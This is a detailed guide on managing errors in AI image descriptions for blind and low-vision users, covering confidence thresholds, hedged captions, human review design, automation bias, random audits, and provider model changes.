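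In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States, including 1,070 with disabilities. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results, and the foundation's *Innovation for Access* (2026) looks more closely at AI descriptions of pictures. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes two of the respondents. One asked an AI tool how to use a medicine and was told to chew four tablets twice a day, but the product was a tube of skin medicine. The other was given wrong information from a tax form, which would have led to serious filing mistakes if a sighted person had not caught the errors.

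These stories show how people catch such errors, though not how common the errors are. The respondent with the tube recognised the mistake because people don't chew ointment. If the product had been a bottle of tablets, a caption that said "four tablets" instead of "one tablet" would have sounded normal.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people about product captions, which suggests that plausible errors are common. Respondents rated missing critical information as the most frequent problem (3.82 on average), completely invented captions as the least frequent (2.66), and partly correct captions in between (3.32). Examples included frozen shrimp described as frozen chicken, which could be dangerous for someone with a shellfish allergy. Telling users "this may be wrong" does little about missing information, because it gives them no reason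 to suspect that the caption left out an allergy warning.

The major commercial systems don't indicate how reliable each output is, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a December news report on a review of the field.

### Compare silence with a possible error

Blind people disagree about how much risk to accept. One of the six Twitter users in MacLeod and colleagues' first study preferred shorter captions that she could rely on. Another wanted more information, even if some of it was wrong, so that he could decide what to believe. This is a strong argument against withholding every doubtful caption, which would take that decision away from him and exclude him from something sighted people can see. The counterargument is that he can judge a caption only by how plausible it sounds, and people in the same study explained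 away captions that should have made them suspicious.

The choice therefore depends on whether a hedge leads people to reject wrong captions much more often than right ones. Let p be the probability that the caption is right, S the cost of having no usable caption, and E the cost of believing a wrong one. Suppose the hedge leads people to reject a share w of wrong captions and a share r of right ones. The expected cost of a hedged caption is then

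p × r × S + (1 − p) × [w × S + (1 − w) × E]

The first part is the loss from people rejecting right captions. The second is the loss from wrong captions, both those people reject and those they believe. If people believe everything they hear, publishing without a hedge has an expected loss of (1 − p) × E. Saying nothing has a loss of S.

The table uses the invented values S = 2, w = 0.5 and r = 0.2. The penalty for a wrong caption is 3 for a holiday photo and 500 for a medicine label.

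| Picture | Probability right | Publish without a hedge | Publish with a hedge | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 80% | **0.60** | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Holiday photo | 40% | 1.80 | **1.66** | 2.00 |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2.40 | 2.08 | **2.00** |
| Medicine label | 99% | 5.00 | 2.91 | **2.00** |

For the holiday photo, the service should publish the caption without a hedge when its chance of being right is above about 56%, add a hedge between 24% and 56%, and give no caption below that. Hedging every caption would do harm here, because people would reject some good captions for little benefit. For the medicine label, a hedge isn't worth using until the caption has about a 99.4% chance of being right, because even when the hedge halves the number of errors people believe, the remaining errors are too harmful.

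The values of w and r matter a great deal, and none of these studies measured them. A customer can estimate them by reading captions to blind testers, with and without the hedge, and asking what they would do next. Both the right and the wrong captions should include some that sound ordinary and some that sound odd. MacLeod and colleagues' experiment lacked captions that were correct but odd.

A service that can't reliably read the dose on a medicine label can still tell the user what it does recognize. It could answer, "This looks like a box of tablets. I can't read the name or strength reliably. Would you like to call a volunteer?" This general description is safe because nobody would take a medicine based on it. Giving the name without the strength would be riskier, because the user might assume it was the usual box. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt,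 2026) gives the example of a person holding two almost identical medicine boxes.

Several of the Maryland participants already followed such a rule and asked sighted people about medicines. Some respondents in the product survey used ScripTalk, which identifies medicines by radio tags, so no camera has to read the label.

The service can choose the right response only if it knows what the user wants. Someone who sends a photo of a bathroom shelf may be asking about tidiness or about tablets. Be My AI described the first photo before it let users ask anything, and six of the 11 Maryland participants considered this a serious limitation. Letting people ask first would shorten the answer and let the system identify when an error could be dangerous.

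### Alt text in Microsoft Office

Microsoft has tried several of these options in Office, where the author can see the picture but a blind reader of the finished document can't. When the company introduced automatic alt text in 2016, Office suggested a description only if the service had high confidence in it. Staying silent about doubtful captions avoided many bad suggestions if the confidence scores were reliable, but it left the hardest pictures to authors, who might write nothing.

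Some suggestions carried the comment "Description generated with high confidence", which Microsoft now tells authors to delete. Wording like this, which stresses being right, led MacLeod and colleagues' participants to put more trust in captions that didn't fit. The comment also couldn't help anyone recognise confident errors, because those would carry it too.

In November 2025, Microsoft changed Office to generate alt text only when the author asks for it, although some newer computers still generate it automatically. An author who asks for a description is probably more likely to read it than one who never noticed it appear. But authors who don't think about alt text won't ask, and their pictures may end up with no description. Automatic generation adds a description to those pictures, but the author may never read it.

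Office also prompts authors to approve text that AI has written. The prompt gives the author a clear chance to compare the text with the picture and separates approved text from untouched drafts. Approval doesn't prove that the author looked, since approving a description takes less effort than correcting it.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these changes reduced the number of wrong descriptions that reach readers. The *ROME* study checked PowerPoint but didn't compare designs, so it doesn't settle the question.

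An organisation could run that comparison itself by giving similar groups of authors different settings and checking the finished documents. It should count missing descriptions as well as wrong ones, or the setting that produces the least alt text could look best. Detecting a fall in wrong descriptions from 10% to 5% would take roughly 430 pictures in each group, and more if many came from the same few authors.

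## Organise the human review

The choice of reviewer affects which errors a review can catch. An author who approves alt text in Office usually knows why the picture is in the document, but other services send doubtful captions to people who have never seen the picture.

| Reviewer | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's author | Knows the picture's purpose | May not know what a blind reader needs | Before publication |
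| Trained describer | Knows what to include | May not know the subject | Queues that can wait a day or two |
| Subject specialist | Can name the beetle or the farm tool | Scarce and expensive | Archives that can wait for weeks |
| Crowd worker | Available in large numbers | Lacks context, and is a stranger | Public pictures of everyday scenes |
| Volunteer on a call | Can ask the user to move the camera | May not know the subject | Users who need an answer now |

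Reviewers need the picture at full size, the text around it or the user's question, and a short guide to what a caption should include. They should be able to accept the caption, edit it, write a new one, or mark the picture as undecidable. Without the last option, a reviewer who can't identify a blurred bottle has to guess. The service can send undecidable pictures to a specialist or abstain.

Splitting the review into two stages saves time. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), one annotator graded each caption as perfect, acceptable, or having grammar mistakes, minor errors or major errors. Captions below "acceptable" went to a second annotator, who marked something to replace, add or delete, made the change, and then checked the new version. These annotators averaged 2.2 rounds per picture. However, if the first annotator grades a wrong caption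 as acceptable, nobody checks it again.

Review also lets another person see the picture, which may show a face, a letter or a prescription. Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use with Image Analysis* tells customers to get explicit consent before sharing data, share as little as possible, and set retention periods for both pictures and captions. A service should therefore ask users before it sends a private photo to a reviewer, remove the location data, and delete the reviewer's copy afterwards. Private photos shouldn't go to crowd workers. Archives should check their donor agreements, which may restrict sending pictures to an outside company.

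### Whether to show the caption first

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what to tell reviewers about a deferred picture. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 camera-trap photos from the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 because its scores fell in a range where people were likely to do better. Each person saw 20 photos with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photos so that the model was wrong on half of them.

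The table shows how often people were right. The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral helped, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and concentrated more, though the study didn't measure how long they took. Showing them the model's prediction did harm. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 percentage points less than with no message. When the model was right, seeing its prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. People tended to struggle with the same photos as the model, and they followed its predictions more when they were unsure.

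These two effects suggest when showing the prediction does more harm than good. If x is the share of deferred answers that are wrong, the change in average accuracy is

5.1 × (1 − x) − 8.7 × x

This is zero when x is 37%. In the earlier invented test, 144 of the 400 deferred captions (36%) were wrong. If the same effects applied to captions, showing reviewers the captions first would barely change average accuracy, but reviewers would accept more of the wrong captions, which the review is meant to catch.

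The effects may well differ for captions, because these photos were so hard that people did little better than guessing, whereas most reviewers can tell a dog from a goat. Bondi and colleagues also gave the test to two experts on the Serengeti photos. Knowing about the deferral helped both, but the other effects varied, and the researchers don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks.

A reviewer has to see the machine's caption to correct it, but the interface can delay showing it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an interface for reading X-rays that does this. Readers first select the features they see, give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. The screen then shows the AI's prediction, its score and a heatmap, and readers give a final answer.

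A similar procedure for captions would be:

1. Show the picture and its context, with a note that the service was unsure.
2. Ask the reviewer to type the main objects and what is happening, in a few words.
3. Show the caption, without its score.
4. Let the reviewer accept it, edit it, rewrite it or mark the picture as undecidable.
5. Save both answers and the time taken.

The saved answers show how often someone typed "dog" and then accepted "goat". The reviewer loses little by not seeing the score, because they already know that the caption fell below the threshold.

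### How a draft changes what people write

In *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) studied 12 Microsoft employees writing alt text, mostly for pictures from their own PowerPoint slides. The employees started with an empty box, then described the same pictures again starting from PowerPoint's automatic text. The researchers rated the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 4. Descriptions started from an empty box averaged 2.96, and those started from the automatic text averaged 2.38.

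An author who described one photo from scratch mentioned the woman's dark curly hair, her glasses and her espresso cup. When the same author later started from the automatic text, "A person sitting on a table", they left out all of these details and kept "sitting on a table", although the woman was sitting at the table.

The order may explain part of the drop, since people may not bother to describe a picture fully a second time. But some authors said they had matched the length or vagueness of the automatic text. Eight of the 12 still preferred having it.

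Authors and readers also had different standards. Eight of 11 authors rated "a person sitting on a table" acceptable, but every screen reader user in the study rejected it. One author accepted "A large crowd of people" for a picture of a festival where everyone wore white and red, a detail the author had included when writing from scratch. Three of the six screen reader users wanted alt text to explain why the picture was there, which many authors didn't consider.

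Suggestions about what to include, such as the setting and the main action, improved the text in 12 of 24 comparisons with PowerPoint's usual box and made it worse in three. An organisation should therefore write its review guide with screen reader users and ask them to judge a sample of approved captions. A sighted person still has to check those captions against the pictures.

Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, found similar problems with spoken descriptions of short videos. Their 30 novices took an average of 38 minutes to describe a video from scratch, 31 minutes with a basic AI draft and 14 with a better one. In a cooking video, both drafts left out an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included it, compared with five of the eight who had the better draft and one of the six who had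 the basic one. Only one of 13 people corrected a draft that said to turn a piece of paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90. The researchers suggest withholding the draft until the describer has watched the video once.

AI drafts can still improve alt text when the writer doesn't know the subject. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026), 12 university staff wrote alt text for figures from research on human-computer interaction, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Eleven specialists rated a selection of the texts. On average, they gave those written with ChatGPT 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.41 for completeness, and those written without it 3.73 and 3.80.

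The staff rated their own knowledge of the field at about 2 out of 5, while the participants in Mack and colleagues' study mostly described their own slides. ChatGPT was also much stronger than PowerPoint's captioning system was in 2021. But people who need a draft because they don't know the subject will also find it hard to check. The staff asked for improvements in fewer than 10% of their requests to ChatGPT, and those who knew least about the field tended to accept its text unchecked. One description put every sensor in a classroom diagram at the centre of its group, although some were at the end. The study didn't rate ChatGPT's unedited text, so it can't show whether the staff improved it.

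Even wrong output can help people write better descriptions. In an experiment at Brighton's museums, correcting wrong tags led cataloguers to write richer records. The experiment was small and informal, so the improvement may simply have come from giving those records more attention.

### What makes reviewers accept errors

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured automation bias among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change a correct judgement.

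A standard measure of this influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 70% and the expert settles on 55%, the expert has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. Automation bias wasn't more frequent then, but the resulting errors were larger.

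Extra work can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check supposedly AI-extracted emissions figures against tables in company reports. Those who had to type the right number after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly suffered. Caption reviewers may be similarly tempted to accept a wrong caption when accepting takes one click and correcting takes a minute of typing. A "wrong" button that sends the caption to someone else for rewriting would reduce that temptation.

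Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, while a bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no consistent difference. Reviewers correctly handled 82% of the figures with altered digits, but only 31% of those with errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. This suggests that bonuses and effort can't make up for a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge.

Trained describers may do better than these paid volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the bias's size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

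Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists whose software flagged possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The overall fall could reflect justified trust or less careful checking, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

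A manager can measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing captions with known errors into the queue. If a reviewer gets 20 of these a week and catches 60 of 80 in a month, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of about 9 points either way. Some of these captions should describe unusual scenes as if they were ordinary, because such errors are easy to accept.

### How Amazon Augmented AI routed work

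AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched Augmented AI in 2020 to connect a customer's model to human reviewers. The customer set a condition, such as a score below 0.6, and the service sent matching results to people and returned their answers. It could also send a random sample regardless of score, so customers could audit results that would otherwise skip review. Several people could review the same item.

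AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives examples for text, speech and pictures. The picture example uses Amazon Rekognition to find adult or violent content, so a captioning customer would have had to connect their own model.

Several reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. If three people each miss 20% of wrong captions independently, a majority vote misses

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

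This halves the misses but takes three times the work. The gain is smaller if all three reviewers see the same wrong caption first, because it can mislead them in the same way. Each should record what the picture shows before seeing the caption or anyone else's answer.

AWS closed Augmented AI to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for crowd work, closed to new customers on the same date, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Anyone starting now needs another supplier or their own queue. A simple queue needs one record per picture, containing the caption, score, reason for deferral, deadline and assigned reviewer.

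### How many reviewers to hire

Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures a day, defers 40% of them, and allows 45 seconds for each review:

10,000 × 0.40 × 45 / 3,600 = 50 hours a day

If each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the 50 hours take nine people. At the earlier wage of 18 an hour, they cost 900.

Forty-five seconds is optimistic. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study took 48 seconds to check one number, even after some practice. Staff in Raees and colleagues' study took up to 20 minutes to describe four figures with ChatGPT, an average of up to five minutes each. The table adds some likely extra steps one at a time.

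| Work included | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| 4,000 reviews at 45 seconds | 50 |
| Plus 10 seconds each to note what the picture shows first | 61 |
| Plus five minutes in total, instead of 55 seconds, for one picture in ten | 88 |
| Plus a second review of 10% of the work | 97 |

The last figure requires 17 people and averages about 87 seconds per picture, close to the 100 seconds assumed when setting the deferral threshold.

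At 45 seconds per review, each percentage point increase in the deferral rate adds 1.25 hours of work a day. Asking reviewers simpler questions and deferring less often can greatly reduce this work. Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferring 1% of camera-trap pictures would leave people about 1,000 a month to check instead of 109,000. They only had to decide whether an animal was present, so this would take at most about three hours instead of 302.

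### When the queue overflows

If each picture takes 45 seconds, as estimated, but the reviewers have only 45 hours a day between them, they can handle 3,600 of the 4,000 pictures deferred each day. The backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 8,000 after 20 working days. If reviewers take the oldest picture first, a new one then waits about 2.2 working days, and the wait keeps growing.

Setting priorities changes which captions wait. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) compares first-come, first-served review of medical scans with a system that puts AI-flagged scans first. It measures the wait from when a scan enters the queue until a clinician first reviews it. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 captions each day are for safety instructions and go first. Reviewers can finish those the same day, but they then have time for only 3,100 of the other 3,500.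 The backlog still grows by 400 a day, and after 20 days an ordinary caption waits about 2.6 working days.

If managers ask for faster work so that reviewers clear all 4,000 in 45 hours, each review must be cut to 40.5 seconds. If a new collection then raises the number to 6,000, each review gets only 27 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would then rely more on the machine, at a time when the pictures are least familiar.

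Publishing captions automatically after a deadline is worse. In the invented test, 20% of captions with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 were wrong. Publishing 400 of these a day without review would let through about 80 wrong captions, and the system might still list them as having gone through the review queue.

It's safer to keep the captions unpublished, tell users when to expect a description, and warn managers once the backlog exceeds a day's work, so that managers can bring in more reviewers or postpone new collections. Someone who needs an answer immediately, such as a person holding a medicine bottle, should get a volunteer call instead of a place in this queue.

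### Does the reviewer add accuracy, or just take the blame?

Human review can become a formality. A reviewer with ten seconds per picture, no knowledge of the subject or no power to withhold a caption will catch few errors, but the organisation will still record that a person approved each caption. If a caption then harms someone, the organisation can blame the reviewer for a failure that its own staffing made likely.

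The Museum Platform's *AI dilemmas* (2026) describes how checking can lapse. The company used Microsoft's service to add tags, text recognition and alt text to a library's website. The only real testing was at the start, on about a dozen pictures. The library was enthusiastic but couldn't test the results in depth because the project officer had left. Even if the library had formally approved the captions, readers could not have taken that as evidence that they were accurate.

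Review can be worthwhile even when reviewers miss some errors. In the invented test, reviewing the 400 deferred captions costs 280 in total, while publishing them without review would cost 720. The two totals would be equal if reviewers left 104 errors instead of 16. If they accepted every caption, the total would be 920, which is 200 more than publishing without review.

To find out whether human review improves accuracy, an organisation needs to compare the reviewed results with those of the machine alone and a person alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) shows why one comparison isn't enough. Clinicians assessing possible melanomas did 8.4 percentage points better with AI support than without it, but 2.1 points worse than the AI alone, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With added explanations, they did 3.3 points worse than the AI alone, which is harder to attribute to chance.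 People can also add a lot of accuracy. On a coding benchmark, the AI alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%.

A captioning customer can run this test on a random sample of deferred pictures, with four versions of each caption: the machine's own, one by a person who never sees the machine's, one by a reviewer who sees it from the start, and one by a reviewer who sees it only after noting what the picture shows. Different people should write the last three, and graders shouldn't know which version they are reading. The improvement over the machine is then

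(wrong captions corrected − right captions spoiled) / captions reviewed

If reviewers correct 110 of the 144 wrong captions and spoil 14 of the 256 right ones, there are 96 fewer errors across the 400 captions, and the error rate falls from 36% to 12%. If people working without the machine's caption have an error rate of 8%, showing them the caption adds errors, and the organisation has to decide whether the time saved justifies them. If reviewed captions are no more accurate than the machine's alone, the organisation should change the process or stop describing the captions as checked by a person.

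## Find the confident errors that were never reviewed

Reviewers never see captions that score above the threshold, however well an organisation runs its review. In the invented test, reviewers would record that 36% of the captions they checked were wrong. Nobody could tell from those records that 5.5% of the published captions were wrong, or notice if that figure doubled.

Retraining a model on reviewers' corrections may not fix these errors, because the corrections come from pictures that got low scores. If a captioner reports sheep on empty hillsides with a score of 0.95, those pictures never enter the review queue, so the new training data includes no corrections for them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, argue that a model can't detect such errors itself, so someone has to label examples. Retraining may help once people have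 found the errors. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that the language model BERT made fewer high-confidence mistakes after retraining on examples aimed at its blind spots, though that was a text task.

### Audit a random sample

An audit checks captions that the service has already published.

1. List every caption published without review in the past month, including any that skipped the queue for another reason, such as an expired deadline.
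2. Decide how many to check, then have a program draw them at random. An auditor who stops as soon as the results look good will underestimate the error rate.
3. Have two people mark each caption separately against its picture, using the rules from the original test and without seeing the score.
4. Calculate the error rate and its range.
5. Correct the wrong captions, and record each one's score, model version and kind of picture.

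At 100 seconds per caption, 300 captions take each person a little over eight hours.

Finding no errors in 300 captions doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct captions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If reviewers check n captions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Sixty correct captions rule out only error rates above about 5%, and you would need 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

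Suppose instead that the audit finds five errors in 100. The usual margin of error gives 5% plus or minus 4.3 points, but that approximation is poor when there are so few errors. An exact method uses the rate at which five or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time as the lower limit, and the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time as the upper limit. A spreadsheet can calculate both:

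lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, 5, 96) = 1.6%

upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, 6, 95) = 11.3%

For x errors in n captions, the last two numbers are x and n − x + 1 for the lower limit, and x + 1 and n − x for the upper limit. A customer who needs selective risk to be at most 10% therefore can't be sure the service achieves this. Fifty errors in 1,000 captions would narrow the range to 3.7%–6.5%.

### Check more of the unusual and costly pictures

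A simple random sample contains few of the pictures that matter most. Suppose a service publishes 60,000 captions a month, including 2,000 for unusual scenes and 1,000 for food packaging, where an error could harm someone with an allergy. A random sample of 500 captions would include about 17 for unusual scenes and eight for food packaging. The auditor can instead draw a separate random sample from each group.

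| Group | Published | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 1,710 |
| Unusual | 2,000 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 1,100 |
| Food packaging | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 40 |
| All | 60,000 | 500 | 68 | | 2,850 |

Dividing 68 by 500 gives 13.6%, which is far too high. As in the original test, the auditor has to weight each group's rate by its share of published captions:

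57/60 × 3% + 2/60 × 55% + 1/60 × 4% = 4.75%

The margin of error is about 1.9 points, almost the same as for a simple random sample of 500. The customer loses no precision overall and learns much more about the two small groups.

A program can sort pictures into the groups by source or with a detector of unfamiliar pictures. Unusual scenes that the detector misses fall into the ordinary group, but the overall estimate is still sound as long as the auditor samples that group too.

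The results can also change the review rule. At the earlier prices, with an error costing 5, the 1,100 errors on unusual scenes cost 5,500 a month, while reviewing all 2,000 captions would cost 1,400. The food packaging is harder to decide because the error rate is uncertain. If an error there costs 50, publishing costs 2,000 at the measured rate and review costs 2,500. But four errors in 100 is consistent with a rate of up to 9.9%, at which publishing would cost 4,950. The customer should check more packages before deciding, or review them all in the meantime.

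### Search where errors cluster

An audit measures the error rate but finds only a few dozen of the 2,850 errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method is better for finding errors. It groups cases by similarity and confidence score, checks some from each group, and then concentrates on the groups with the most errors while still checking some from the others. For example, if the audit finds a caption that mentions sheep on a hillside where there are none, a reviewer can check every published caption for similar pictures. Searching the captions for "sheep" would be quicker, but it would miss hillside pictures where the captioner left out sheep that were there.

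*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) proposes a measure that compares the number of errors found with the number the scores predict. If the 100 unusual captions in the audit had calibrated scores averaging 94.5%, the scores would predict 5.5 errors. The auditors found 55, so the ratio would be 10. A ratio near 1 would mean that the scores were about right for that group. Errors from a targeted search shouldn't be counted in the overall error rate, because they come from a group where errors are common.

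### What user reports catch

Users can report errors between audits at little cost to the organisation. They are most likely to notice a caption that contradicts something they know. For example, a participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study doubted the price of a dog bed. A blind person has little chance of noticing a plausible error or an omission, so they will rarely report either.

Alt text makes this worse because web pages don't normally display it. The people who hear a caption can't check it against the picture, and most sighted visitors never see the caption. An organisation can reduce the problem by letting sighted visitors and staff turn on a view that shows the picture and caption together.

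The reporting tool has to work with a screen reader, and it should accept "this doesn't sound right" without requiring a correction. It should also save the picture, caption, score and model version, with the user's consent if the picture is private. Someone must then compare the caption with the picture, since users will also report correct captions that sound odd.

The number of user reports is a poor measure of caption quality. If users report 57 of the estimated 2,850 errors, they catch 2%. A fall to 20 reports the next month could mean that the captions improved, that fewer people visited, or that the errors became more plausible, and only another audit can show which.

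### When the service changes without notice

An audit covers only the model that wrote the audited captions, and the provider may replace that model at any time. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) followed the tagging services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft for 11 months, from April 2018 to March 2019. After a pilot with 30 pictures, they sent the same 1,650 personal photos and 5,000 COCO photos to each service about every eight days. They anonymized the services as A, B and C.

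The only reported changes in the highest-scoring label were in service A, where it changed for 16.2% of the personal photos and 5.9% of the COCO photos. When that label stayed the same, the largest reported change in its score was about 0.00001.

The services didn't make the changes visible to developers, and customers couldn't request the model from a particular date. Two services also changed the capitalisation of their labels, which could break a program that searches for "Dog". The evidence about announcements is weaker than the evidence about labels, because the researchers examined the documentation on only one day, in August 2018. They also didn't mark labels as right or wrong, and they counted a switch from "car" to "automobile" as a change, so the 16.2% isn't an error rate.

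In another example of a confident error, service A labelled a picture consisting of a single white pixel. The labels included "microwave oven" and "sky", with scores from 51% to 95%.

Scores can jump when labels change. A follow-up paper, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020), compared one service's first and last responses for 6,680 pictures over about four months. The responses had changed for 331 pictures. Among these, 1,054 label scores had moved by more than 0.01, with an average rise of about 0.10. One picture went from "window" at 0.559 to "water transportation" at 0.984. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would have sent that picture to review at first, but later published it automatically.

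More services changed in later years. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) found that accuracy changed by more than one percentage point within a year in about a third of 36 combinations of a commercial service and a test set. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) found changes between 2020 and 2022 in over 60% of 63 such combinations, which included speech and text services as well as image taggers.

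Confidence scores sometimes rose while accuracy fell. On recordings of spoken digits, the confidence scores of Microsoft's speech service rose by about 32 points between 2020 and 2021 on answers that hadn't changed, while its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.1%. The accuracy of Everypixel, an image tagger, fell by more than 20 points on COCO pictures, although its average score rose slightly. The researchers suggest that an update had removed correct labels with low scores.

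A rise in scores is more dangerous than a fall. Suppose the captions in the invented test stay the same and their scores are spread evenly within each band. If every score drops by 0.1, about 150 more captions fall below 0.6, and reviewers soon complain about the longer queue. If every score rises by 0.1 instead, about 100 more captions pass, perhaps 20 of them wrong, and nobody has a reason to complain because the queue is shorter.

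Cummaudo and Barnett's team propose a program that sends a fixed set of labelled pictures to the service on a schedule and compares the responses with stored ones. If a label disappears or a score moves too far, the program can block further requests, issue a warning or record the change. A captioning customer can adapt this method, but comparing the exact text of captions would raise too many alarms. It's better to compare the objects mentioned and the share of captions above the threshold, then have a person mark the captions that changed. The set should include a blank picture.

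This needn't cost much. *HAPI* lists Microsoft's 2022 price for tagging as $10 per 10,000 pictures, so a daily run of 500 would cost 50 cents. Microsoft has also made changes easier to trace since 2019. Version 3.2 of its service uses the latest model by default, but customers can request a particular model, and each response includes the model version. Customers should store that version with every caption.

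### When the provider retires the service

When a version is retired, every customer using it has to change. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists 13 September 2026 as the retirement date for versions 1.0, 2.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.1 of the Computer Vision API, the older name for the service. Microsoft told customers in its *Updates Archives* (2023) to move to version 3.2 before then.

Those who did should plan to move again. Microsoft will retire Image Analysis on 25 September 2028, and calls to it will fail after that. The migration guide lists no exception for version 3.2. In the guide, Microsoft asked customers to have a migration plan by 25 September 2026, so anyone without one is already late.

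For captions and tags, the guide suggests GPT models to customers who want to build their own solution, and Content Understanding to those who want a managed service. It suggests separate products for reading text and analysing faces, so one call to the old service may become several. It also recommends testing the replacement before using it in production.

Another provider's tags are unlikely to match the old ones. In the 2019 study, the three services shared a top label for fewer than 5% of the pictures in each set. Any rule that matches particular words will also need rewriting.

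### When the score disappears

A review rule such as "publish if confidence is at least 0.6" can't work if the new service returns no confidence score. If the customer's program treats the missing score as 0, every caption goes to review, and the service with 10,000 pictures a day needs 125 hours of reviewing instead of 50. If the program skips the check, it publishes every caption. The program should stop and alert someone instead.

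According to Microsoft's release notes up to May 2026, Content Understanding still gives confidence scores only for documents. Customers define the fields the service fills in for each picture, so they could add a "certainty" field, but they would have to test it like any other stated confidence.

A GPT model may not supply word probabilities either. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed them as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Support can also vary between versions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one tester could get the probability of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Requests that also asked for two or more alternative tokens worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the other two. Newer models have since replaced these, so customers should test the model they plan to use.

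The old service's score applies only to its own captions, so it can't be used to judge the new service's captions. While the old service still works, a customer should run both on the same marked pictures and choose a new signal of doubt, such as agreement between several captions or a yes-or-no check of each claim. Until that signal has passed the test, people should review every caption whose errors could do harm.

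### When to repeat the test and reset the threshold

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model, or the version in the response changes | Rerun the full test, check calibration and reset the threshold |
| The fixed test set gets different captions or scores without an announcement | Do the same, and pause automatic publishing if errors have increased |
| The customer changes the prompt, settings, picture size or file format | Rerun the full test and reset the threshold |
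| The customer changes provider, or the score disappears | Choose and test a new signal, then set a new threshold |
| A new collection or group of users brings different pictures | Mark a sample of them and consider a separate threshold |
| The share of captions above the threshold jumps in either direction | Audit recent captions before changing the threshold |
| The upper limit from an audit exceeds the permitted risk | Check more captions, or raise the threshold and audit again |
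| A user reports a confident error that could cause harm | Check similar captions and audit that kind of picture |
| The captions get a new use, such as alt text instead of archive search | Redefine what counts as wrong, re-estimate the cost of an error and reset the threshold |
| Reviewers' costs or error rates change | Recalculate the threshold from the existing test |
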